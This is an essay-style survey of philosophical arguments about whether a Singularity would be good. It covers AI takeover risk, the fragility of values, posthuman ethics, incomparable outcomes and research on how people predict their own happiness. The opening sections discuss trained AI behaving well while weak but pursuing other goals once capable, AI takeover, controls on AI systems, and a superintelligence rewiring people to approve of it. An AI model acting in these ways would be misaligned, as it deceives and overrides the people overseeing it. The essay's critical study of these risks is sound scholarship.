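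Only a small part of all possible goals would protect people. That alone doesn't show that a superintelligence will probably have one of the others, because nobody will pick its goal at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet most published books are readable because authors choose the letters. Whether a superintelligence's goal protects people depends on how well its builders can control which goal it ends up with.

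Yudkowsky once saw the Singularity as good almost by definition, but now thinks people can't control it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). They compare the builders to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people invented contraception once they were clever enough to have many new options. In the same way, training might produce a machine that behaves well while it has few options and pursues something else when it has more.

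Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, found premises that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not fully explain. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses them of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. This seems partly fair. If a superintelligence is by definition a mind that nearly always gets what it wants, the definition implies that it would win a conflict with us, but it doesn't settle what a superintelligence would want or whether anyone can build one.

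Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected that the thesis depends on three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the aims its builders intend, whether an AI with other aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If the pessimistic answers are independent, being 99 per cent sure of disaster requires being about 99.7 per cent sure of each, because 0.997³ ≈ 0.99. Even odds on each would give 0.5³ = 0.125, or a one in eight chance of disaster, which is far from certain but still alarming. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that the answers are not independent, since a sufficiently capable machine makes all three pessimistic answers more likely.

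William MacAskill, a co-author of *No Easy Eutopia*, wrote in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he considers an AI takeover a serious danger but puts the risk far below certainty. Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It* say that present safety research is insufficient, though not irrelevant. MacAskill questions their confidence, because researchers may soon have help from AI systems about as capable as people and could buy more time with controls on those systems. He also expects the intelligence explosion to be milder than some fear, with perhaps three to five years of progress in the first year after AI takes over AI research. He thinks how people govern the explosion matters much more than when it happens, though another commenter replied that nobody is governing it.

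MacAskill's question is a strong reply to the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but a weak reply to the claim that the present course is too dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is also narrower than their book's title. It concerns machines built with current techniques and understanding, so even they leave room for a Singularity that goes well by some other route.

### Losing one part of what matters

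Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that getting most of a machine's values right could still leave a future with almost nothing of worth in it. He imagined minds that have every human value except one. A mind without our dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted the feelings we enjoy, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third mind might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, because it placed no value on conscious experience. *Complexity of value*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

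One objection is that any successful mind would need something like boredom, since a mind that never tries anything new will miss better methods. Yudkowsky answers that such a mind would explore only until more exploring stopped being useful, and would then repeat the best thing it had found. It would value novelty only as a means, whereas people also want it for its own sake.

His own *In Praise of Boredom* makes value look less fragile than the telephone number analogy does. It names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value, and says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these. He calls making such a list a fool's errand. But if these few qualities are enough for friendship, a future could lack many of our other values and still keep much of its worth.

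Muehlhauser and Helm support the fragility argument by imagining a genie that will enforce one moral theory literally throughout the universe. Told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. Told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. Told to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. A superintelligence would probably understand what we meant, but this is a weak objection because understanding our intentions does not ensure acting on them. A better objection is that builders need not write down a theory at all. They can train a system on many examples of what people approve of and correct it afterwards if it lets them, whereas the genie allows no corrections, so a single omission is fatal.

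### Why survival might not be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the worry to futures in which no machine takes over. They call a future "eutopia" if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50 per cent. They count extinction as zero and use gambles to compare the values of other futures. Eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and early extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

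Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a world that most people would be delighted to reach. A hundred billion happy people live as they like, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that this world could still miss most of what was possible, through flaws that its inhabitants might never notice. Its people might own conscious digital beings, or might give them votes and so hand them control of a society in which human values mattered. The population might stay small when it could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives. People might also misunderstand wellbeing and fill the world with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, when these were what mattered.

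They suggest thinking of the future's value as a product of many factors. Suppose there are ten, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a society reaches 0.8 on every one. The product is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so the society has about a ninth of the value it could have had. If value is instead a sum in which each factor has a weight of one tenth, the same society scores 0.8. The difference grows when the flaws are concentrated:

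| Levels of the ten factors | Value as a product | Value as a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Eight at 1, two at 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

On the product view, a society needs about 0.93 on each of the ten factors to be mostly great and about 0.99 on each to reach eutopia. On the sum view, success on one factor can make up for failure on another. Neither view seems right for every factor. A universe without consciousness may have no value, whatever else it contains, so consciousness looks like a multiplier. But a life with little music can still be rich in friendship, which suggests that those two goods add. If one factor multiplies the average of the other nine, a society that scores 0.8 on all ten is mostly great, at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

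The result also depends on whether the factors are independent. Suppose each factor has a 0.8 probability of being 1 and is otherwise 0. The expected product is again about 0.11 if the factors are independent, but 0.8 if they all succeed or fail together. They might do so if future people found the right moral view and acted on it, since the same wisdom would improve every factor. A later essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) considers whether most people will aim at the good.

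Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their view is not intuitively obvious. It implies that, for many futures that look wonderful, we should prefer a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to getting that future for certain. Anyone who would refuse the gamble is treating the wonderful future as worth at least 60 per cent of the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it is surprisingly hard to state a plausible moral view on which near-best futures are easy to reach.

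A future can also fall far short of the best without being bad. A contribution to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren, since our own world with all its harm and pain removed might have only such a fraction. A future that scores 0.11 could be a great improvement on the present.

### Whether "it depends" is a verdict

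Chalmers declines to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He thinks we are uncertain about both the facts and the values but can still make tentative generalisations about which outcomes are better and which actions make them more likely. This is a form of the conditional view, which I. J. Good held in 1959, that whether the Singularity is good or bad depends on how it comes about.

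A claim that the Singularity will be good if some condition is met is useful only if people can check the condition, or bring it about, before the outcome arrives. "The Singularity will be good if the machines want what is good" tells people almost nothing they can use. Chalmers offers a more useful condition when he proposes that the first machines more intelligent than people should be strongly averse to building successors, so that people can study each generation before permitting the next. He calls the method far from foolproof, but people could at least find out whether a laboratory was trying it.

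If the outcome depends on a condition of this kind, we can judge each course the Singularity might take, but not yet the Singularity as a whole. Much of the disagreement about the default outcome is over how likely the condition is to be met. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will almost certainly not be met if people carry on as they are now, while MacAskill thinks that many modest measures could improve the odds. Both sides can agree that a Singularity that meets the condition would be better than one that doesn't. That is enough to choose between two ways of building a superintelligence, but not to decide whether to build one at all.

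## Whether human values apply to what comes after

When we call one kind of Singularity better than another, we assume that "better" will still apply to the worlds we are comparing. Vinge doubted that it would, writing near the end of his 1993 essay that the new era is "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". If he was right, we couldn't call life after the Singularity good or bad even if we had an accurate forecast of it.

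### Minds that merge and divide

Vinge thought the classical frame of good and evil rested on the idea of "isolated, immutable minds" that can communicate only slowly. In an hour of talking, a person can convey only a tiny part of what they know, and speaker and listener remain separate people. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster when they wanted to. He thought they could also copy parts of themselves, merge with one another, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem.

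Several moral concepts seem to need separate, lasting minds. Suppose Anna borrows money from Ben and promises to repay it. If Anna then becomes two people, both remember making the promise, and it is unclear whether each owes the whole sum or half. If one of them merges with Ben, debtor and creditor are the same mind, which can cancel the debt whenever it likes. Similarly, we think a thief deserves punishment because she is the one who stole, but a mind that has absorbed a tenth of her memories, along with those of nine honest people, is not clearly the one who stole.

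Consent matters because it expresses a person's own wishes. If two minds are so closely linked that the wishes of one flow into the other, it may be impossible to tell whose wishes the consent expresses. If a mind was copied a minute ago, deleting one of the two copies might be a killing, or it might be no worse than making a person forget the last minute.

These cases are hard, but they don't make the concepts useless. Companies merge and divide, and the law has rules about who inherits their debts. Vinge likewise thought certain notions of ethics would still apply, and suggested there might be rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

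Other concepts need much less. Agony is bad even if it lasts ten minutes and the mind that feels it then merges with another. A merged mind can understand a proof as well as a separate one can, and Vinge thought that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. But even where we know that suffering is bad, we might not know how much of it there is. If ten copies of a mind feel exactly the same pain at the same moment, there may be ten pains or only one running on ten machines.

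The concepts that stop applying are mostly ones we use to judge how individuals treat each other, but we would judge the Singularity largely by how good the resulting world is. A world of merged minds in constant agony would be bad even if nobody in it could make or break a promise. Fairness is harder to apply to such a world because it requires separate people, but Vinge's reason still supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew.

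### Roden's dilemma

The philosopher David Roden considers even stranger minds. *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010) takes up Vinge's suggestion that a superintelligence might not be aware of itself as a lasting subject of experience, in which case autonomy and responsibility would not apply to it. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) adds that such a being might be unable to experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse for it. That threatens more than promises and desert, because we usually judge a world partly by how well the lives in it go.

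Roden also imagines descendants of ours who think together in shared images instead of sentences. They might lose the ability to believe that Lima is in Peru, and gain an ability we have no concept of. Promises and contracts could disappear too, since they may depend on thoughts structured like sentences. Roden avoids calling such a change an enhancement, because that would assume a common scale for measuring what these beings had lost and gained.

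Roden's dilemma is about responsibility. He argues that people who develop a technology ought to consider what it may lead to, including posthumans, which he calls accounting. If the posthumans are alien enough, accounting may be impossible. The alternative is discounting, or considering only the effects on humans and their modestly enhanced relatives. He thinks that would be irresponsible because it ignores what may be the largest effects of our actions. In the 2010 paper he described the result as a duty to "evaluate the unevaluable".

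Roden illustrates the difficulty with *Accelerando*, a novel by Charles Stross in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to keep up, and pulverise inhabited planets to put the matter to more productive use. Stross, as the author, can make this world dreadful, but Roden points out that people who met real posthumans would have no author to tell them whether the posthuman world was dreadful. They could not simply assume that a world of posthumans without humans was worse than a world of humans without posthumans.

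The people on those planets are human, so our values apply to their deaths. The only difficulty is weighing those deaths against whatever the posthumans gain. Someone who thinks only humans matter never has to make that comparison, so the dilemma arises only for people who think posthumans matter in their own right.

One objection is that minds so alien can't exist. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a way of thinking that nobody could translate into ours. To treat a creature's noises as speech, we have to match them with beliefs about the world, mostly ones we consider true. If we could never do this, we would have no reason to think the creature was speaking or thinking. The same argument seems to apply to values, since we recognise that a creature values something by making sense of what it pursues.

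Roden replies in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* that the argument shows at most that someone could interpret posthumans, though perhaps not us. This seems right. People in ancient Crete could read the script now known as Linear A, but nobody today can. Knowing that the surviving tablets are readable in principle does not help an archaeologist read them, and a person who must judge posthumans before they exist is in a worse position because she has nothing from them to study.

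But Roden doesn't think the barrier is permanent. He denies that human beings have a fixed essence that limits what they can understand. We already extend our minds with tools, such as written methods for multiplying numbers too large for our unaided sense of quantity. In the same way, minds able to think in both sentences and shared images might explain each kind of thinker to the other.

Roden defines posthumans by their independence rather than by any inner quality, a view he calls the disconnection thesis. He describes humanity as a network that includes people, languages, cities and even toothbrushes, all of which depend on the network and help it function. Part of the network becomes posthuman if technical change lets it survive and reproduce outside the network, much as a new species splits off from an old one. Its descendants are posthuman too. The thesis implies nothing about what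 posthumans would be like, and Roden thinks we probably could not work that out from the starting conditions and would have to let the process run. He suggests that a simulation powerful enough to predict the result might itself set off a Singularity.

He therefore tries to resolve the dilemma by arguing that we have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves, since we ought to evaluate posthumans and can do so only once they have begun to appear. He prefers becoming posthuman, because we could then help shape the new kind of life rather than only watch it.

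The obvious objection is that the attempt might go terribly wrong. Roden answers that a rule against any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly everything, including giving up a technology. A more moderate rule would require evidence of danger before stopping anything, and he thinks that evidence won't exist until a disconnection is close. Nobody could have guessed that the work of nineteenth-century logicians such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege would lead to computer programming and change the world. He also argues that precaution makes sense only if we know the worst case, which we don't. That last argument is weak, because we can see that extinction is bad enough to be worth avoiding without knowing the worst case.

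A more basic problem with Roden's proposal is that it gives us a judgement in hindsight. An engineer with a duty to find out whether a bridge is safe must do so before traffic crosses it. If she opens the bridge and watches it collapse, she has learned the answer but failed in her duty. The proposal is more convincing for the gradual disconnections Roden also describes, in which some posthumans can still talk with us. We could then learn from the first small steps, provided that we could still refuse the later ones.

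The bioethicist Søren Holm is more pessimistic, concluding in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (2016) that assessing the ethical desirability of such a future is "close to impossible". He describes the different routes by which people might become posthuman, then asks whether the resulting future would be good, how good it would be, and whether it is desirable. He considers the obstacles to answering philosophical, so a more accurate forecast would not remove them. His conclusion is plausible for "the posthuman future" in general, because the phrase covers an enormous range of worlds. It is much less plausible for every particular world, since a future in which posthumans suffered without relief would be easy to assess.

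Whether human values apply to posthumans also depends a lot on how alien posthumans have to be. Roden quotes a definition from Bostrom that counts a being as posthuman if at least one central capacity, such as its healthy lifespan, greatly exceeds anything people can now reach without new technology. By that standard, a woman who stays healthy for five hundred years but is otherwise like people today is posthuman, and many of our values would still apply to her.

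### Values we have not yet discovered

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) offers a way for human values to apply even to lives we cannot imagine. He compares us to chimpanzees, which lack the mental capacity to understand human ambitions or philosophy. We may be unable to form a realistic idea of what posthumans would care about, just as we cannot visualise a sphere in 200 dimensions. He thinks some of these unimaginable lives could be extremely valuable.

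Bostrom argues that someone can want such a life without giving up human values for alien ones. He draws on a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with them and had thought about them as clearly as you could. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette while wishing that he didn't, and on this theory his craving does not make smoking one of his values.

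On Lewis's theory, your values depend on what you are now disposed to want, even if you don't know what that is. A man who has never heard a string quartet may already be disposed to love quartets if he came to know them well. If so, quartets are already a value for him, even though he would rather go fishing. Bostrom suggests that some features of posthuman life may likewise already be among our values, although we lack the senses and intelligence to appreciate them.

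If so, Vinge was wrong to think that our standards can't apply to a very different world. But the theory doesn't establish what we would value in such a world. The man might hate quartets, and we might be horrified by posthuman life if we knew it well. Bostrom claims only that some posthuman values may be ours already, which is a reason to find out more but not to expect a good result.

Bostrom himself raises another difficulty, that a posthuman descended from you might be too different to be you. He compares this to doubts about whether souls in heaven, having lost most of their bodily attributes, are still the people who died. Adding abilities seems to threaten identity less than removing them, and an education can transform someone's intellectual life without making them a different person. He also thinks we can care about things other than our own survival. We might be content if some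 parts of ourselves flourished in a being that was no longer us, though we may not know which parts we could bear to lose until we understand the options better.

### How technology changes what people value

Bostrom's reply concerns values that people have without knowing it. People also acquire new values, sometimes because of technology. The contraceptive pill is a standard example. When American regulators approved it in 1960, many people believed that sex belonged only within marriage. Their reasons were partly religious and partly practical, since an unmarried woman who became pregnant could face disgrace and have to raise a child alone. The pill greatly reduced that risk. Over the following decades, sex before marriage became widely acceptable in many countries.

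The philosopher Ibo van de Poel uses this case to explain value change. He cites Tsjalling Swierstra, one of the philosophers who study how technology and morality change each other, a process they call technomoral change. Van de Poel refers to the pill's "(alleged)" effect on sexual morality, and the caution is reasonable, because attitudes might have changed a good deal without the pill. More women were earning their own living in those years, and penicillin had already made syphilis curable.

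He also separates describing such a change from asking whether the values themselves changed. A historian can show that fewer people condemned sex before marriage in 1990 than in 1950. That doesn't settle whether premarital sex was wrong in 1950 and later became permissible, or was permissible all along and people were slow to notice.

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology can change moral beliefs and practices. It can add options, change the drawbacks of a choice, make new relationships possible, change what people in a relationship expect of each other, shift power between them, or change how people perceive a situation. The contraceptive pill worked in several of these ways, since it made sex less risky and gave women a way to prevent pregnancy without their partner's cooperation. A Singularity might work in all six ways at once. For example,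 the ability to copy oneself would be a new option, and it would make relationships with copies possible for the first time.

*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that technology can also affect the concepts people use to make judgements. One of its examples is brain death. Before mechanical ventilators, a patient whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, so doctors rarely had to ask whether someone with a beating heart was dead. The question became common once ventilators kept such patients breathing, and transplant surgery made it urgent. A doctor in 1900 who tried to judge modern intensive care would have lacked both the facts and one of the main concepts doctors now use to think about it.

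New technology can also leave people morally uncertain, rather than moving them directly from one set of convictions to another. Van de Poel and his colleagues have studied the contraceptive pill, brain death and the early pregnancy test, and argue that this uncertainty helps to explain why new technology can be so disruptive. When people no longer know which rules apply, they have to work out new ones. The inhabitants of a post-Singularity world might be as unsure about it as we are, at least for a time.

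### Whose values should decide

If the Singularity changes people's values, someone judging it in advance must decide which values to use. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) discusses this question in connection with radical human enhancement. He considers the values we hold now, the values we expect to hold afterwards, and values that bind us whatever we want. He doubts that the idea of such binding values is coherent, and finds it plausible that we have no alternative to acting on our present values.

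Present values have the advantage of being available to us now, but judging by them might lead us to condemn changes that later turn out to be improvements. Blackford suggests that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of some traditional reasons for going to war.

Blackford answers that our present values already include some openness to change. Most children, for example, want to grow up even though they have some idea that adults care about different things. The philosopher Nicholas Agar holds that experiences one species properly values may have no value for another, and that we should therefore judge enhancement by human values. Blackford replies that human values need not include a wish to remain human, since it may be natural for people to chafe at human limits.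 This makes present values less conservative than they look, but also less useful here, because we can't tell from them which changes in our values to accept.

If we instead judge the new world by the values of the people who will live in it, since they will know it best, any future that makes its inhabitants approve of it will count as good. A superintelligence could get a perfect score by rewiring everyone to be delighted with whatever it did. This standard can also leave us unable to choose between futures. Suppose we could create either a world of merged minds or a world of separate people, and the inhabitants of each would rate their own world 90 out of 100 and the other 20. Whichever world we chose, its inhabitants would say that we had chosen well. And if everyone dies, there will be no later values to consult, so we can't use this standard to judge the outcome that people fear most.

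A better standard might be the values that would survive reflection, as in Lewis's theory. Under this standard, some of the prejudices of 1950 would not count, because people would drop them after a clear look at the facts. The opinions of people whom a machine has rewired would not automatically count either. But nobody can apply the standard fully in advance, because it depends on what we would want if we were perfectly acquainted with things we can't yet experience.

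Becoming acquainted with something can also change the person judging it. Someone who takes heroin to find out what it's like may end up wanting it, and even wanting to want it, because of what it has done to his brain. Lewis's condition of clear thinking is meant to exclude such cases. With heroin, we can ask doctors and former addicts whether the user is thinking clearly. Nobody could tell us this about the first person to acquire a posthuman mind, so we wouldn't know whether she was delighted because she understood something new or because the change had impaired her judgment. People might also reach different conclusions even if they all reflected perfectly well.

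These faults matter most when the standards disagree, and sometimes they agree. People today would condemn a world of endless torment, its inhabitants presumably would too, and it is hard to believe that clearer thinking would lead anyone to favour it. The standards are more likely to disagree about futures that their inhabitants love and we find repellent.

### When neither outcome is better

Even someone with settled values and full knowledge might be unable to rank two outcomes. The outcomes may be incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. If neither of two parcels is heavier, they must weigh the same, but the philosopher Ruth Chang has used what is often called the small-improvement argument to show that value may work differently.

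Imagine a world $N$ in which ordinary people live well, with families, music and private thoughts, and a world $M$ of merged minds that understand nearly everything and have no privacy at all. Suppose a judge who knows both worlds thoroughly thinks that neither is better. To test whether they are equally good, we improve the first world slightly. Let $N^+$ be the same as $N$ except that nobody catches colds, which makes it a little better than $N$. If $N$ and $M$ were exactly equal, then $N^+$ would have to be better than $M$ too:

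$$N = M \ \text{ and } \ N^+ > N \ \Rightarrow \ N^+ > M$$

The judge may find it absurd that a cure for colds could settle a choice between two such different forms of life. If $N^+$ is not better than $M$, then $N$ and $M$ are not equal. Since neither is better than the other, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them.

Chang argues that such things can still be compared, because besides being better, worse or equally good, one can be "on a par" with the other. She calls two things incomparable only when none of these four relations holds between them. Other philosophers, notably John Broome, think "better than" is vague in these cases, much as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. On all these views, the judge has not overlooked a fact that would make one world clearly better.

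The test is easy to misuse, though. Suppose a traveller lifts two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier. She adds a sock to one and still can't tell. She shouldn't conclude that their weights are incomparable, because a pair of scales would settle the matter. She just can't feel such small differences by lifting. The test can show that there is no fact about which of two things is better only if the person judging knows enough about them to be confident that neither is better, rather than merely being unable to say which is.

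We are in the traveller's position with posthuman lives. We can't tell whether $M$ is better than $N$, and the cure for colds doesn't help us decide, but we should expect that when we know so little about $M$. Roden's summary of his argument mentions both value incommensurability and cognitive inaccessibility, but most of what he describes is better evidence of inaccessibility. A mind we can't understand may still have a better or worse life than ours. Vinge's claim that the new era does not fit good and evil is about the facts themselves, so he would need to show that even a fully informed judge could find no answer. His remarks about merging minds provide such an argument for some moral concepts, but not for suffering.

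If we merely can't tell which option is better, we can try to learn more, and someone can sensibly think there's a 60 per cent chance that $M$ is better. If there is no fact to discover, that probability makes no sense and further research would be pointless. It is also a mistake to treat incomparable options as equal, as people sometimes do. When options are equal, any small advantage decides the matter, so a cure for colds would be reason enough to choose $N^+$ over $M$.

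Incomparable outcomes also cause trouble for expected value, which requires a number for each outcome. If we set the value of $N$ at zero, no number can represent the value of $M$, because it would have to be neither greater than, less than, nor equal to zero. But we can still compare some gambles that include $M$. Suppose one way of bringing about the Singularity has a 30 per cent chance of leading to $M$, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 50 per cent chance of $N^+$. Another has the same chance of $M$, but a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 60 per cent chance of $N^+$. Anyone who prefers $N^+$ to extinction should prefer the second, whatever merged minds turn out to be worth.

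## How well people judge lives they have not lived

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can learn what matters about some lives, including ordinary ones such as a parent's, only by living them. If posthuman lives are like this, learning more about them in advance won't tell us whether they would be better than ours. Psychologists can test part of Paul's claim by asking people to predict how a certain life would feel, then comparing the predictions with reports from people who lead it.

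### Dracula's offer

Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. You would never grow old and would have extraordinary powers, but you could never go out in the sun or become human again. On the standard account of rational choice, summarised in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025), you should choose the option with the higher expected value on your best evidence. To do that, you need to know how much you would value life as a vampire, which depends on what that life is like. You can find that out only by becoming a vampire, so you can't work out the expected value beforehand, however carefully you reason. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* calls this "the argument from radical ignorance".

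Becoming a vampire would also change what you want. The thought of drinking blood may disgust you now, but in a year you may look forward to drinking it every evening. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches you something you could not have learned without it and changes what you value. Villiger, who has surveyed the debate, calls these two effects epistemic and personal transformation. An experience can have the first effect without the second, as when tasting an unfamiliar fruit teaches you something but leaves you much the same person.

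Paul's gap covers only the part of a life's value that depends on what living it is like. If vampires had to kill people for their blood, you would have a good reason not to become one, even if you didn't know what being one is like. In the same way, someone can object to a Singularity that kills everybody without knowing what it is like to be the machine that does it.

### Asking those who went first

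The simplest reply to Paul is that you can ask a vampire. In the New Statesman's version of the story, Dracula offers to introduce you to a dozen of his friends, who will all recommend the undead life. Suppose you could question a thousand people who were much like you before they became vampires. If 800 rate their new lives 20 points above their old ones and 200 rate them 10 points below, your estimate of the gain is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−10) = 14 points. You can use that estimate in your decision even though you still don't know what being a vampire is like.

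The number could mislead you because any vampires who hated the life may have walked out into the sun, leaving only the contented ones to ask. Another objection, from the Mindscape podcast's introduction to an interview with Paul, is that other people's reports don't tell you whether the choice is good from the standpoint of the person you are now. This seems right when the experience changes people's values, because the vampires' enthusiasm may result from that change. The objection is much weaker when the experience only teaches them something, as tasting the fruit does.

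The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, deals with changing values by treating a person as a group of selves who value different things. He had spent a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His method is to take a weighted average of the values that a person's past, present and future selves put on each outcome. For example, a woman now values a childless life at 60 and life as a parent at 40. If she had a child she would come to value being a parent at 90, and if she didn't her values would stay as they are. Leaving her past selves aside, let $w$ be the weight she gives her present self. The two lives then score

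$$\text{parent: } 40w + 90(1-w) = 90 - 50w \qquad \text{childless: } 60w + 60(1-w) = 60$$

With equal weights, parenthood scores higher, 65 to 60. It scores lower if she gives her present self a weight above 0.6, so the result depends a good deal on a weight she has to choose. She also has to get the figure of 90, presumably from parents, and assume that their 90 means the same as hers. Pettigrew's method can therefore handle a change of values she foresees, but it doesn't replace testimony.

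A society deciding whether to go through the Singularity has nobody to ask, because we know of no civilisation that has been through one. A couple deciding whether to have children, by contrast, can ask many different parents what it is like. A few volunteers might link their minds years before everyone else, and others could interview them. But they could only describe being linked while billions of people were not, which may be very different from living in a world where nearly everyone is linked.

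Weighting is also harder for a society. Suppose ten billion people are alive now and a trillion posthumans will live later. If every being gets the same weight, people now alive have about 1 per cent of the total, and the verdict depends almost entirely on what the posthumans think of their own world. If present people get all the weight because they are the ones choosing, the method becomes judging by present values. A woman who gets her own weights wrong suffers much of the harm herself, but a society would impose its choice on members who wanted different weights.

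Paul suggests that you can choose based on whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become. That may be a good enough reason for one person to accept Dracula's offer, but it is a poor reason to start a Singularity, because whoever started one would be choosing for everyone, including people who do not want to find out.

### Predictions against experience

When there is nobody to ask, people rely on imagination. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) tested how well this works by studying tenure decisions, which determine whether junior professors at American universities get a permanent post, usually after several years. The researchers wrote to 97 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin and to 123 former ones whom the university had considered for tenure in the previous ten years. Thirty-three of the assistant professors predicted,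 on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be at various times after getting or not getting tenure. Among the former assistant professors, 47 who had received tenure and 20 who had been denied it reported how happy they were.

| Time since the decision | Predicted, with tenure | Reported, with tenure | Predicted, without tenure | Reported, without tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
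| 6 to 10 years | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected those who got tenure to be about 2.5 points happier over the first five years than those who were denied it. People who had been through the decision reported a difference of about half a point, small enough to be due to chance. The assistant professors' predictions for later years were roughly right. These figures are uncertain because only seven respondents had been denied tenure in the past five years. The groups may also have differed from the start, because professors who expected to be most miserable without tenure may have worked hardest to get it.

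To rule out such differences, Gilbert and colleagues questioned the same people before and after an event that none of them could control. They approached 57 voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, had predicted an average happiness of 4.07 if he won, but they reported 5.33. Their rating of how good a governor Bush would be had also risen, from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 7, although he had not yet taken office. On election day they had not expected their opinion of him to change.

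Gilbert and colleagues explain such errors partly by what they call the psychological immune system, the excuses and consolations by which people recover from bad news. It works best when people don't notice it, so they don't allow for it in their predictions. This would explain why, across the tenure study, the election study and another on romantic break-ups, people overestimated lasting unhappiness much more than lasting happiness. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones. Among the other causes they list is that people may imagine a different event from the one that happens. "Going blind" can describe slowly losing one's sight to a disease or losing it in a moment while rescuing a child from a fire, and someone who imagines one may experience the other. The phrase "merging with another mind" must cover a far wider range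 of possible experiences.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, compared whole ways of life and relied less on memory. They recruited 49 patients with kidney failure, most of whom needed a machine to filter their blood for about three hours, three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. Everyone carried a palm-sized computer for a week. It beeped at a random time in each 90-minute or two-hour stretch of the day, and they recorded their mood on a scale from −2 to 2.

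The dialysis patients' moods averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's 0.83. Both averages were on the pleasant side of the scale, and the difference between them could easily be chance. When asked to imagine being on dialysis, the healthy people predicted an average mood of −0.38, which is on the unpleasant side.

The patients were also wrong about how they would have felt if they had never had kidney trouble. They guessed that their moods would have averaged 1.16, well above what the healthy people recorded. This is a problem for anyone who relies on testimony, because the patients remembered their moods during the week accurately and most had presumably been healthy once. A vampire who accurately reports how good his life is could likewise misjudge how much better it is than yours.

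The patients may have been using the scale differently, calling a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubt this, because other studies had found the same gap with scales that leave less room for interpretation. Only 35 per cent of the patients they approached took part, but those who declined rated their usual mood similarly. Henry and colleagues knew of only two published studies that had sampled dialysis patients' experiences from moment to moment, including the one by Riis and colleagues. *Unraveling fatigue in hemodialysis patients* (2020), which also used momentary sampling, found signs that patients may overstate their tiredness when they look back on it, suggesting that people can misreport even lives they have lived.

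### How large the error is

In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argue that part of the error comes from how researchers ask their questions. A researcher describes an election defeat, then asks people how happy they will be "in general" some time later. Many take this to mean how happy they will be when they think about the defeat. Afterwards the researcher asks how happy they are without mentioning the election, so their report doesn't measure what they predicted. Levine and colleagues found that students could predict their feelings about the result of the 2008 American presidential election fairly well, but overestimated its effect on their happiness in general. They then combined 84 studies and found that people overestimated by about 0.8 of a standard deviation when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, and by less than half as much when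 researchers asked about the event itself or asked straight after it.

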